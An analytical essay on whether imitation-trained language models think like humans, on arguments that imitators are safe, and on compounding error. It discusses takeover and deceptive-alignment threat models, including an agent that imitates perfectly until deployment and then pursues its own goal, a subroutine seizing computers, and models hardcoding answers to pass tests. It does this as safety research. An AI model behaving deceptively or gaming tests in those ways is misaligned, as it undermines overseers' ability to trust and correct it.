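### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.) Suppose someone multiplies two large prime numbers and posts the product, followed by the primes. Multiplying them is easy, but to predict the primes from the product, a model must factor it, which is far harder. Scientists learn their results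 by running the experiment, while the model has to predict the results section from the text before it. A writer may spend a day polishing a paragraph that the model must predict word by word as it reads.

Mistakes are another example. To predict what a person will write, the model has to predict mistakes that the person doesn't foresee. If the model then acts out its prediction, it will write the same mistakes, but this doesn't mean that it is as error-prone as the person.

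Yudkowsky concludes that the training keeps rewarding improvement past human level. He also argues that the model's task is different from being a human and harder, so it would be surprising if the model ended up thinking as humans do.

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives an example in which a predictor and a simulator behave differently. A hash function turns a text into a string of random-looking characters. Anyone can compute the hash of a text, but recovering the text from the hash is practically impossible. Suppose many documents print a hash followed by the text it came from. The people who made them started with the text. A faithful simulation would do the same, choosing a text and computing its hash before printing the hash and then the text.

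Training discourages the model from settling on its own text before it prints the hash. When the model predicts the first character of the hash, it has no information about which text the author chose. If there are 16 possible characters, the best forecast gives each a probability of 1/16, for an average log-probability of −2.77. A model that had settled on its own text and put 90% on the matching character would be right only one time in 16, and would average −4.70. So the trained model prints a random hash and then an unrelated text, whereas an honest author's hash would match the text. Once the hash is printed, producing a matching text would require reversing the hash, which none of the authors could do.

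This supports Yudkowsky's distinction between a predictor and an imitator, at least for imperfect models. It shows that they can fail at things people find easy because training scored them on something else. It is weaker evidence about their motives, since a model could be very bad at hashes and still react to an insult much as a person would.

### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement's page *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* describes an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar, just as a language model has to predict individual writers rather than an average one. Nobody would expect her to get drunk in the process. Being drunk would cloud her thinking and make her predictions worse, since she might confuse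 drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Anybody who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore keep her sober.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the same about anger. People can predict an angry friend by letting themselves get a little angry, which works because the friend's brain is built like theirs. A language model doesn't start out with a brain like a human's, so it can't predict anger this way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company that trains a model only on humanity's kindest writing. They think its beautiful sentiments might move them to tears, but "It wouldn't be real." They claim that human-like behaviour doesn't establish a human-like mental state, and that anybody who thinks it does needs a further argument. They don't claim that no machine could have such a state.

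The actress example works best for states that interfere with prediction. Drunkenness clearly does, but an aversion to lying doesn't have to, so training wouldn't particularly tend to remove it or add it. The actress also had a personality and plans of her own before she walked into the bar, while a network has neither before training. If there is something with its own aims behind the imitation, training must have created it, and the example can't explain how because it starts with a performer who already exists.

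As with the novelist and the poisoner, once software carries out a character's words, the consequences depend on the character. The actress's own wishes would start to matter if she departed from the script. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to expect that a model will depart from the character it is playing, and showing that it doesn't feel what the character feels isn't enough.

### Jan Kulveit's reply

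The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit posted a long reply under the 2023 essay the day after it was published. Kulveit accepts that learning to predict text needn't stop at human level, but disputes the step from "the task is harder than being human" to "the model probably won't think like a human".

Human brains also work largely by predicting, in their case what they will sense next. There is no upper limit to how hard it is to do that perfectly, too. Kulveit mentions a friend who analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper on the Higgs particle and needed a mental model of vast numbers of particle collisions to understand what the detectors recorded. The difficulty of perfect prediction therefore can't distinguish models from people. Kulveit instead looks for the difference in the data each receives, how each is built and the limits on what each can compute.

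Brains and models can't predict everything, so both have to use their limited computation where it reduces error most. Sometimes the way to predict a person's systematic mistake with the least computation is to go through the same faulty reasoning. Random mistakes are hardly worth the effort, which is Kulveit's answer to Yudkowsky's hypothetical mind that can guess the nonsense words someone is about to invent. Attempting a hard task also doesn't make a predictor clever. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, which is little evidence of their abilities.

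Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, illustrates this with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing remarkable.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being human isn't enough to do the model's task. That is true, but this weaker premise doesn't imply that the model will think in inhuman ways. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that the essay shows that the training task is prediction, while its title says that the resulting models *are* predictors. The reviewer compares this to Turner's point that a network that learned from reward need not want reward. I think the comparison is fair, because a network that learned from prediction error need not be trying to reduce it.

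Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that models will probably think in very unhuman ways, and that with enough training they would become much smarter than people. But Christiano asks whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict a person or *by* predicting a person. One could ask a model to guess how a news story ends, and also to predict a person reasoning step by step about the ending. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from human reasoning steps, which work for it for the same reasons they work for us. Such a model could have very strange internal processes and still do much of its practical reasoning in a human way.

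### The case that imitators are safe

In a paper that *AI Magazine* lists under November 2025, Cohen and Hutter argue from how an imitator behaves, regardless of the mechanism behind it. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and then let everybody die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person on both counts. Training makes an imitator harder to tell apart from people, so the better the training works, the less likely this outcome becomes.

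They then answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over the whole.

- **The attention director** (from Yudkowsky, 2008). Good prediction may require a part that decides what to think about. Its goal would be accuracy, and it might seize the world's computers to get more of it. Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing this part does has ever had a visible effect outside the calculation. The simplest belief it could form is that its choices affect only the calculation, and that belief serves it perfectly well.
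- **The Cartesian demon** (Christiano, 2016). A predictor might take seriously the idea that alien beings are broadcasting its data, and that they will slip in a well-timed "mistake" to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter think this is a needlessly complicated explanation of the data. If it were a good one, we should also believe it about our own experience.
- **The simplicity of optimality** (David Krueger, 2019). "Do it as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "do it as a human would". They reply that no human has ever pursued a goal by taking over the world to make sure of it, so even the most painstaking human work is easy to tell apart from this.
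- **Character destiny** (Branwen, 2022). An imitator might come to believe that it is in a story about an AI that conquers the world, and continue the story. Their answer is that it would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to conquer the world.

The rational subroutine argument, which comes from a tweet by Yudkowsky, is that a system that can simulate people working out how to reach their goals must contain the ability to do so itself. According to the argument, controlling people is the best way to reach almost any goal, so this part of the system will work that out and try to control them. Cohen and Hutter think this confuses two kinds of planning. People plan reasonably well and a bit lazily, and predicting them requires that kind of planning, not a search through everything physically possible.

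They also object that a planning routine only returns a plan. It needs a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do. If an imitator uses the routine to predict how someone would get computers manufactured, the actions on the list are that person's emails and bank transfers, and no computers get made unless something sends the emails and makes the transfers. The routine could directly cause trouble if the actions on its list were changes to the memory of the machine it runs on, but humans don't act that way, so imitating them gives no reason to plan with such actions.

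This argument is a good answer to the fear that a planner within the model's prediction will start acting outside it. It helps less when software carries out the predicted plan, because our safety then depends on whose plan the model predicted.

The deceptive alignment argument comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Cohen and Hutter point out that its examples involve reward training, so they first adapt it to imitation. In the adapted version, training produces a network containing an agent with its own goal. The agent understands that it is in training and that a wrong answer would change its parameters, so it imitates people perfectly until deployment and then pursues its goal. Since it performs as well in training as an honest imitator, training can't distinguish between them.

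Cohen and Hutter doubt that the agent would have those beliefs. The agent exists because it helped to predict human actions, and nothing after the current prediction matters for that purpose. It doesn't need any idea that it will still exist after the next update, or of what "it" is.

They also doubt that the agent could protect itself. Some part of the network has to work out what a human would do, and during training the agent only passes this answer along. "A rock could do that," they write. Each update changes the parameters in whatever direction improves prediction, so the parameters that encode the agent's private goal should gradually come to encode something more useful. The agent can't prevent this, because it can only safely approve the answer, which gives it no way to steer the update. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive. It depends on how the network is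 built, and it gets more complicated if the agent and the imitating part share parameters.

I find the point about erosion more convincing than the point about beliefs. Modern training text includes a lot about how developers train language models, so a network may well have the relevant concepts whether or not it needs them for the current prediction. But even if the network has the concept of training, training would still erode an agent that does no useful work.

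A formal result supports some of this confidence. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. In the failing-test example, it might write a proper fix 60% of the time, ask for help 20%, hardcode 3%, and let a real programmer choose the other 17%. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, there is a limit on how likely it is with the imitator in charge. The imitator's questions to the demonstrator quickly become rarer.

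Ordinary language models have no such arrangement, since their probabilities add up to 100%, leaving none for asking. The theorem also compares the imitator with the demonstrator in the same position, so it offers no protection if a person in that position would do something terrible.

### Unwilling or unable

Matthew Barnett made a similar objection in April 2024, in response to a forum post presenting Cohen and Hutter's paper. Barnett argues that no one has ever controlled all of humanity because no one could, that we have no data on what people would do with that ability, and that some would surely use it. Barnett agrees that imitation is probably safe, but thinks this is because imitators probably won't have godlike powers. That is a much less interesting kind of safety, since many things are safe only because they are weak.

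Vasco Grilo, who posted the paper, defended the appeal to motives. He argued that most people given ten million dollars would invest it and enjoy life, and wouldn't take large risks to reach ten trillion. He added that people usually gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it much faster would already be a poor copy, and that there would be many imitators, which would keep one another in check. Barnett replied that many people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could get away with it, and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% would.

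The first half of Cohen and Hutter's claim, "No human has taken total control", is about ability, and Barnett is right that it is very weak evidence of what a more capable imitator would do. The second half, "Very few would accept extinction", is about motives and holds up fairly well against that objection, since even a tyrant usually wants subjects and has friends and children. Barnett is also "pretty confident" that most people wouldn't choose extinction, but notes that this extrapolates to circumstances nobody has been in. The claim therefore supports the conclusion that imitators wouldn't kill everyone, but gives little reassurance about tyranny.

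Geoffrey Miller pointed out in the same discussion that some people want most or all of humanity dead. Grilo answered that such people won't be the ones training the most powerful models. But a base model learns from everybody's writing, including theirs, and a prompt can make it imitate any sort of writer. If one writer in a million wants everyone dead, and a model's character is drawn at random from all writers in each of a billion conversations, about a thousand conversations would have such a character. Nearly all of these characters would lack the means to do much harm, so here too much of the safety comes from their lack of power.

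The answer to the character destiny argument also depends on weakness. The story about a conquering AI is harmless because its human author couldn't plan a real conquest. A story by an author who could might not be harmless, and the fact that no human can plan one doesn't show that a system that has become more able than any human couldn't.

Papers disagree about whether a pure imitator could surpass human ability. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) takes the traditional view that a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that further gains typically come from acting faster and more consistently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* agrees about imitators but argues that predictors can go further. A predictor might describe the work of a person more capable than anyone in its training data if the prompt implies that such a person exists, but it still could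 not exceed what a conceivable human could do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even an imitator could pass human level. It would learn from nearly everything people have written, so it could plan with broader knowledge than any individual has. It could also run fast searches, write its own tools and copy itself.

A debate about chess in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay shows why the limit is hard to locate. One commenter thought that a model trained only on human games would play like a human, however good it got, because predicting a champion includes predicting the champion's errors. Another replied that if the training records list the winner before the moves, one could ask the model for a game that White wins and might get superhuman play. Douglas and colleagues' example of the avoided queen sacrifice suggests that this won't work reliably. Still,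 predicting every player may take more skill than the model shows when it plays as any one of them.

I wouldn't rely on an imitator's power being limited, partly because Yudkowsky argues that training a model to predict people doesn't cap its ability at the human level. If there is no such cap, Cohen and Hutter's conclusion depends on human motives carrying over into situations that no human has faced. The actress argument gives a reason to doubt that they will, but no mechanism that would make a pure imitator pursue something else.

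### What each side expects, and what models do

The two sides expect much the same behaviour in ordinary conversations but differ over unfamiliar situations in which a model has real power. Yudkowsky and Soares think that whatever produces a model's human-like output isn't very human-like at all, which implies that humane behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to what the model would do in such situations. Cohen and Hutter predict that a pure imitator would still behave recognisably like a person, and that better training would make departures rarer.

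The behaviour of the leading models, good or bad, can neither confirm nor refute the safety argument, because they are not pure imitators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all current cutting-edge language models as RL agents penalized for departing from a purely predictive base model. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, though sympathetic to Cohen, concedes that faithful imitation is hard to build, because the model has to generalize properly even while it keeps learning.

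Base models are better evidence. The base model gave even odds in the coin-flip experiment, as a forecaster with no stake in events would, but the experiment tested only for preferences between tasks that the Assistant likes and dislikes. If there is something behind the mask, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, it might have quite different preferences. Astral Codex Ten observes that a person paid to predict the text of an old manuscript might phone the Oxford librarian who looks after it. GPT could probably explain how to make such a call, but it just predicts the text. This is evidence against an attention director that acts in the world to improve its accuracy.

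The evidence on ability supports Yudkowsky. Another commenter under his essay notes that even GPT-2, from 2019, predicted most text better than people do. People tend not to notice because they test models on the few words they care about, such as the name of a country after "Nairobi, the capital of", while training counts every word equally. Kulveit calls GPT-4 superhuman in breadth, but adds that it needs more data than people do to learn a pattern.

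The evidence on whether language models work internally as people do is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a language model that handles line breaks using helix-shaped structures in its internal activity. People wouldn't describe their own typing that way, but they can't observe their neurons either, and the same post points to the theory that brains organise themselves by predicting what they will sense next. A commenter on the 2023 post *llm cognition is probably not human like* lists studies reporting that brains and language models partly converge in how they process language, though this is far from showing that they have similar goals.

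Christiano's comparison has become harder to interpret. Models often do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning, which suggests that they benefit from steps they learned from people. But writing more tokens also lets a model do more computation, and reward training has since changed the steps models write.

Cohen and Hutter's replies about the attention director and the deceptive agent assume that nothing the network does in training affects what it sees later, which is becoming less true of present models. The assumption holds for a fixed collection of human writing, but it holds less well once developers train on text that earlier models wrote, and it fails for an agent that learns by running commands and reading the results. Kulveit argues in *Bridging Predictive Minds* that language models resemble brains as predictive systems except that they lack a tight loop between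 acting and perceiving the results. If that loop closes, Kulveit expects models to become more aware of themselves, and perhaps to reduce their prediction errors by changing the world.

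## How errors build up over long tasks

An imitation-trained model's actions affect the situations it faces next. Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. The model steers slightly too far left, putting the car 20 centimetres off centre. Few recordings show a car there, so the model's next steering angle is a little worse. Soon the car is half a metre off centre, where there are no recordings. A human would steer back, but the model has no examples of this because the careful driver never needed to do it. A few seconds later, the car leaves the road. This is called compounding error, and it can happen even to a model that matches the driver almost perfectly on the recordings.

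### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the model departs from the demonstrator's choice at an average rate $e$ in the situations the demonstrator meets. Until its first mistake, the model is in those same situations, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most $Te$. In the worst case, a mistake takes the model somewhere unfamiliar and every later step costs 1, so one mistake costs at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

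$$\text{extra cost} \;\leq\; Te \times T = T^2 e$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the chance of a mistake is at most 10% and the damage at most 100, so the expected damage can reach 10. It gets that high only if the mistakes come at the very start. If they are equally likely at every step, about half the run is left on average when one happens, so the expected damage is about 5.

On some problems, one error can lead to many more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example in which each prediction depends on the previous output. A predictor that errs once in a thousand times when given the correct previous output can make about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps when it has to rely on its own.

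The limit on the extra cost is much lower if mistakes are recoverable. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the model has error rate $e$ in the situations it reaches itself, not only in those the demonstrator reaches, the extra cost is at most $uTe$. With $u = 1$ and the same numbers as before, this limit is 0.1 instead of 10.

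To get a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train the model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

DAgger was tested on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track. Plain imitation didn't improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a good distance away and the data didn't show what to do right next to one. With DAgger, the model got into those positions during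 training, and the expert's choice of action there was added to the data.

The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the model reads a word letter by letter and uses its guess at each letter to help with the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on the model's earlier output, so errors had less chance to build up.

DAgger needs an expert who is willing to answer questions about strange situations. It also doesn't help much when mistakes can't be undone. On a road along a cliff, for example, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and then $uTe$ is $T^2e$ again.

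### When plain imitation is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that many researchers were too pessimistic when, for years, they took the quadratic bound to mean that plain imitation is unsuited to long tasks.

An average error rate leaves out how the mistakes are distributed. An $e$ of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that one run in ten contains a single mistake, which might cost 10 on average. It could also mean that one run in a thousand is wrong at every step, which costs at most 0.1. The share of runs with any mistake at all is what limits the damage. Foster and colleagues prove that maximizing log-probability, the usual objective in imitation training, controls this share directly. With $n$ demonstrations, a total reward of at most $R$ and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the shortfall in reward is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no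 more than

$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task doesn't appear in this formula, so if only the final result counts, a longer task is no harder to imitate. If each step can earn up to one point, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$. The proof relies on the model's run and the demonstrator's run being identical up to the first mistake, so the chance of a mistake is the same whichever run one follows.

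This result has three main assumptions:

- Some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic cost can return.
- The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If not, and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$.

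Under these assumptions, no method of consulting the expert, including DAgger, does better for every class of policies. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks. Results on text generation were similar but less clear.

Human writers don't meet the consistency assumption. The programmers who face a failing test, for example, write a proper fix only 70% of the time. Even then, for tasks scored only at the end, longer tasks don't increase the shortfall, but it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations.

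The assumption that the model can match the demonstrator exactly is even more doubtful. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when it fails, for instance when developers distil a strong model into a weaker one. Even if some setting of the model's parameters comes close to the demonstrator, next-token prediction can pick a worse one, whose error grows with the length of the text. They prove that every training objective that adds up a loss token by token has this problem. A different method avoids it in principle, but takes far too much computation to be practical. These results give a reason to expect some compounding error in practice, even though Foster and colleagues have shown that it isn't inherent in imitation.

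### Steering angles

A model trained by imitation can match a demonstrator's token exactly, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors in continuous actions like steering can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step magnified a deviation by 10%, for example, one millimetre would grow to nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

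Errors can build up even in a stable system, one that settles down by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own demonstrator, and a learner with too little data to tell which system it is in. Each demonstrator's way of acting would destabilize the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the demonstrators poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well therefore destabilizes one of the two. In a simulation of a system like this, even random actions eventually did better than every learned policy.

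The result covers any algorithm that learns only from the recordings, including RL on recorded data. But it has exceptions, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that two techniques common in robotics take advantage of them.

With action chunking, the model plans several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the results in between. This helps in a stable system, where the model's small deviations shrink on their own unless it reacts badly to them. Many robot arms are stable in this way because a simple low-level controller keeps the arm close to whatever position the model specifies.

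If the system isn't stable, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in error by learning from ordinary recordings alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the expert's actions during recording. In the driving example, this would mean occasionally jolting the wheel while the careful driver is steering, so that the data include the driver's corrections. They prove that this is enough to avoid exponential growth without asking the expert further questions, which DAgger requires.

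### Learning the wrong cause

An imitator can also fail by learning the wrong cause for the demonstrator's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving model whose camera takes in the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's braking in the recordings very well, but on the road the model never brakes, because the light comes on only after it does. A model that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and drives better.

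More information can make an imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The model that also saw the car's recent path predicted the human driver better, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3). This is probably because a driver's action is nearly always the same as it was a moment earlier, so a model that can work out the previous action can score well by repeating it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In a related failure, a model that sees its own speed learns to predict that a stopped car will stay stopped.

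Held-out recordings don't reveal the fault, since the light and the braking go together there too. To separate the two, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can use any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset either by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the network act with different subsets and comparing the rewards. The second option uses reward to find out what the demonstrator was responding to, which the recordings alone couldn't show.

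This remains an open problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each instance has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any fix works for another. More data doesn't necessarily help, because in the robot controller the paper examines, copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so even a perfect learner would copy it.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

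Douglas and colleagues describe an "auto-suggestive delusion", in which a model treats its own action as evidence of something that never happened. The idea goes back to earlier work at DeepMind. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. An imitator that doesn't know picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the chosen box always held the prize in its training data.

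On a long task this can make a model more stubborn each time it fails. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in module A or module B of a program. The programmers in the training data knew which, and edited the faulty module 99% of the time. Editing the faulty module makes the test pass 90% of the time, and editing the other never does. A model that doesn't know where the fault is edits A, and the test fails. Write $\theta$ for the faulty module, $a$ for the edit and $o$ for the test result. A model that treats its edit as though a programmer had made it computes

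$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

and gives a 91% probability to the fault being in A. But the model's choice of A carried no information, so the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ doesn't belong there. Without it, the probability is 9%. If the model goes on editing A and the test fails twice more, the deluded estimate rises to 99.9%, while the correct one falls to 0.1%.

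The remedy is for the model to treat its own actions as interventions, which provide evidence only through their effects. Ortega and colleagues point out that RL normally does this, because it treats actions as choices made from outside the model of the world. The problem also disappears if the imitator has all the information the demonstrator had, so a coding model that has the bug report may be fine. But people seldom write down all they know, so imitating text gives a model many opportunities to make this kind of mistake.

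### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has drawn a much more sweeping conclusion about language models. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* gives the wording of the slide. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then "assuming independence of errors", an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

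$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

At a per-token error rate of $e = 0.01$, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) calculates that this chance halves about every 70 tokens, or about every 700 tokens at $e = 0.001$. Training can lower $e$, but on this argument the chance of a correct answer still falls toward zero as answers get longer.

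The algebra is right. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption. But dropping that assumption does not by itself prevent exponential decline. The chance that every token is correct is still a product of factors $(1 - e_t)$, where $e_t$ is the error rate at token $t$ given that all earlier tokens were correct. This product shrinks exponentially if $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive level, but not if $e_t$ falls quickly enough. With $e_t = 0.01/t^2$, for example, more than 98% of answers are correct at any length.

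The weaker assumption is that a mistake can never be undone. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice, and correct it, so the probability of error goes up and then down. This is a good reply when only the final answer matters, since a proof can still be valid after a wrong line is crossed out. It doesn't help when the mistake was a command that deleted a database.

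Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question whether all tokens are equally risky. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and suggest separate error rates for these $k$ key tokens and for the rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1% error rate, the chance of a fully correct answer is about 1 in 23,000. If only 90 key tokens carry that risk, the chance is 40%. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text as it gets longer, the chance still falls exponentially, only eleven times more slowly. The argument of Arbuzov and colleagues therefore requires the number of key tokens, $k$, to grow more slowly than the total, $n$. They call that a hypothesis, and say that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one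 benchmark.

How far an error spreads also depends on the task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that code is more robust than poetry because each part of a program depends mostly on nearby parts. This seems to overstate how robust code is, since a wrong assumption in one file can break another file thousands of lines away.

In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun still saw the language-model approach as essentially a dead end. The formula alone can't support that view, because it doesn't determine how small $e$ can get or how often models recover from errors.

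### Models that see their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses LeCun's formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given accuracy per step. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the longest task it completes at least half the time has about $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore let a model handle tasks ten times as long.

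They then tested whether $p$ stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task takes no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

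The models may have done worse in later turns because long inputs are harder to handle, or because they were responding to their own errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but errors in the record still made them worse.

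One would expect this from an imitator, because a page full of wrong sums probably comes from somebody who is bad at sums, and the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. The model's own output serves as evidence about who is writing, as it does for the imitator that hardcodes one answer and then continues as a careless programmer would. This delusion is about the author's competence, whereas the one Ortega and colleagues described was about the state of the world.

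Qwen3 models that had learned through RL to reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may make a model focus less on continuing the text and more on getting the task right. They say the result could also arise because the software removes the model's earlier reasoning from its input and the new reasoning doesn't refer back to the old answers. Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning didn't stop self-conditioning, which suggests that the RL mattered. But removing earlier turns from the input reduced it without any RL.

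The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do more than six without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, did over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Addition is much simpler than real work, where there are many possible actions and often several good plans. However, the team also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of AI agents.

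Other work confirms that errors aren't independent, but finds that the dependence makes long tasks harder. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that on repetitive tasks, accuracy stays almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapses faster than LeCun's formula predicts, because earlier steps raise the error rate of later ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple way to picture this. If the error rate starts at $q$ and each past error adds to the risk in proportion to a constant $c$, the rate at step $t$ is roughly $q(1+c)^{t-1}$. With $q = 0.001$ and $c = 0.05$, it climbs from 0.1% at the first step to 12.5% at the hundredth. The paper doesn't fit these constants to any model, so the numbers only illustrate how a small effect can build up.

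### Drift is not pursuit

If a car trained by imitation drifts out of its lane and somebody puts it back in the middle, it drives normally until the next slip. The drift serves no goal. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, by contrast, still handled the obstacles well but were pursuing the wrong thing. One way to tell the two failures apart is to disturb the system. A drifting imitator strays further, while a competent agent with the wrong goal goes back to pursuing that goal. The theory of compounding error predicts only drift, so it gives no reason to expect an imitator to carry out a long and careful plan against its developers.

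A language model that drifts may start imitating a careless or dishonest writer fairly coherently, rather than just producing nonsense. From the outside, this could look like a change of purpose.

Reward training addresses the cause of compounding error by training a model on its own attempts, including its mistakes. Attempts in which the model recovers score better, so it learns to recover without anyone demonstrating how. But it learns to recover towards whatever earns the score. Suppose that a hardcoded answer unexpectedly fails its test. A pure imitator may have few examples of what a programmer does next and could easily get confused, whereas a model with long practice at passing tests may try a second trick, and then a third. Such a model can't be counted on to fail at long tasks the way imitators do, because its developers have trained that weakness away.

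A model can get this kind of practice without being rewarded for results. DAgger and the on-policy distillation that Tang and Yen used also train a model in situations its own actions have led to. But the model learns to recover by doing what its teacher would do, which is an improvement only if the teacher's aims are good.

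## How much reward training changes a model that began as an imitator

A model that practises on checkable tasks starts with habits it learned from human writing, and the practice teaches it to correct its mistakes in favour of whatever scores well. Some people expect advanced AI to be about as decent as its human sources, while others expect it to be ruthless, and much of their disagreement is about how many of those habits survive. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, makes the pessimistic case specifically enough that parts of it can be checked.

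### Two sources of competence

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), which is about artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, starts by observing that a dirt clod isn't a ruthless sociopath because it can't do anything. An AI that founds and runs companies for years, or invents a new science, must have some way of finding actions that work, since random actions would never achieve these things. Byrnes thinks there are, in practice, only two plausible explanations for how an AI could find such actions.

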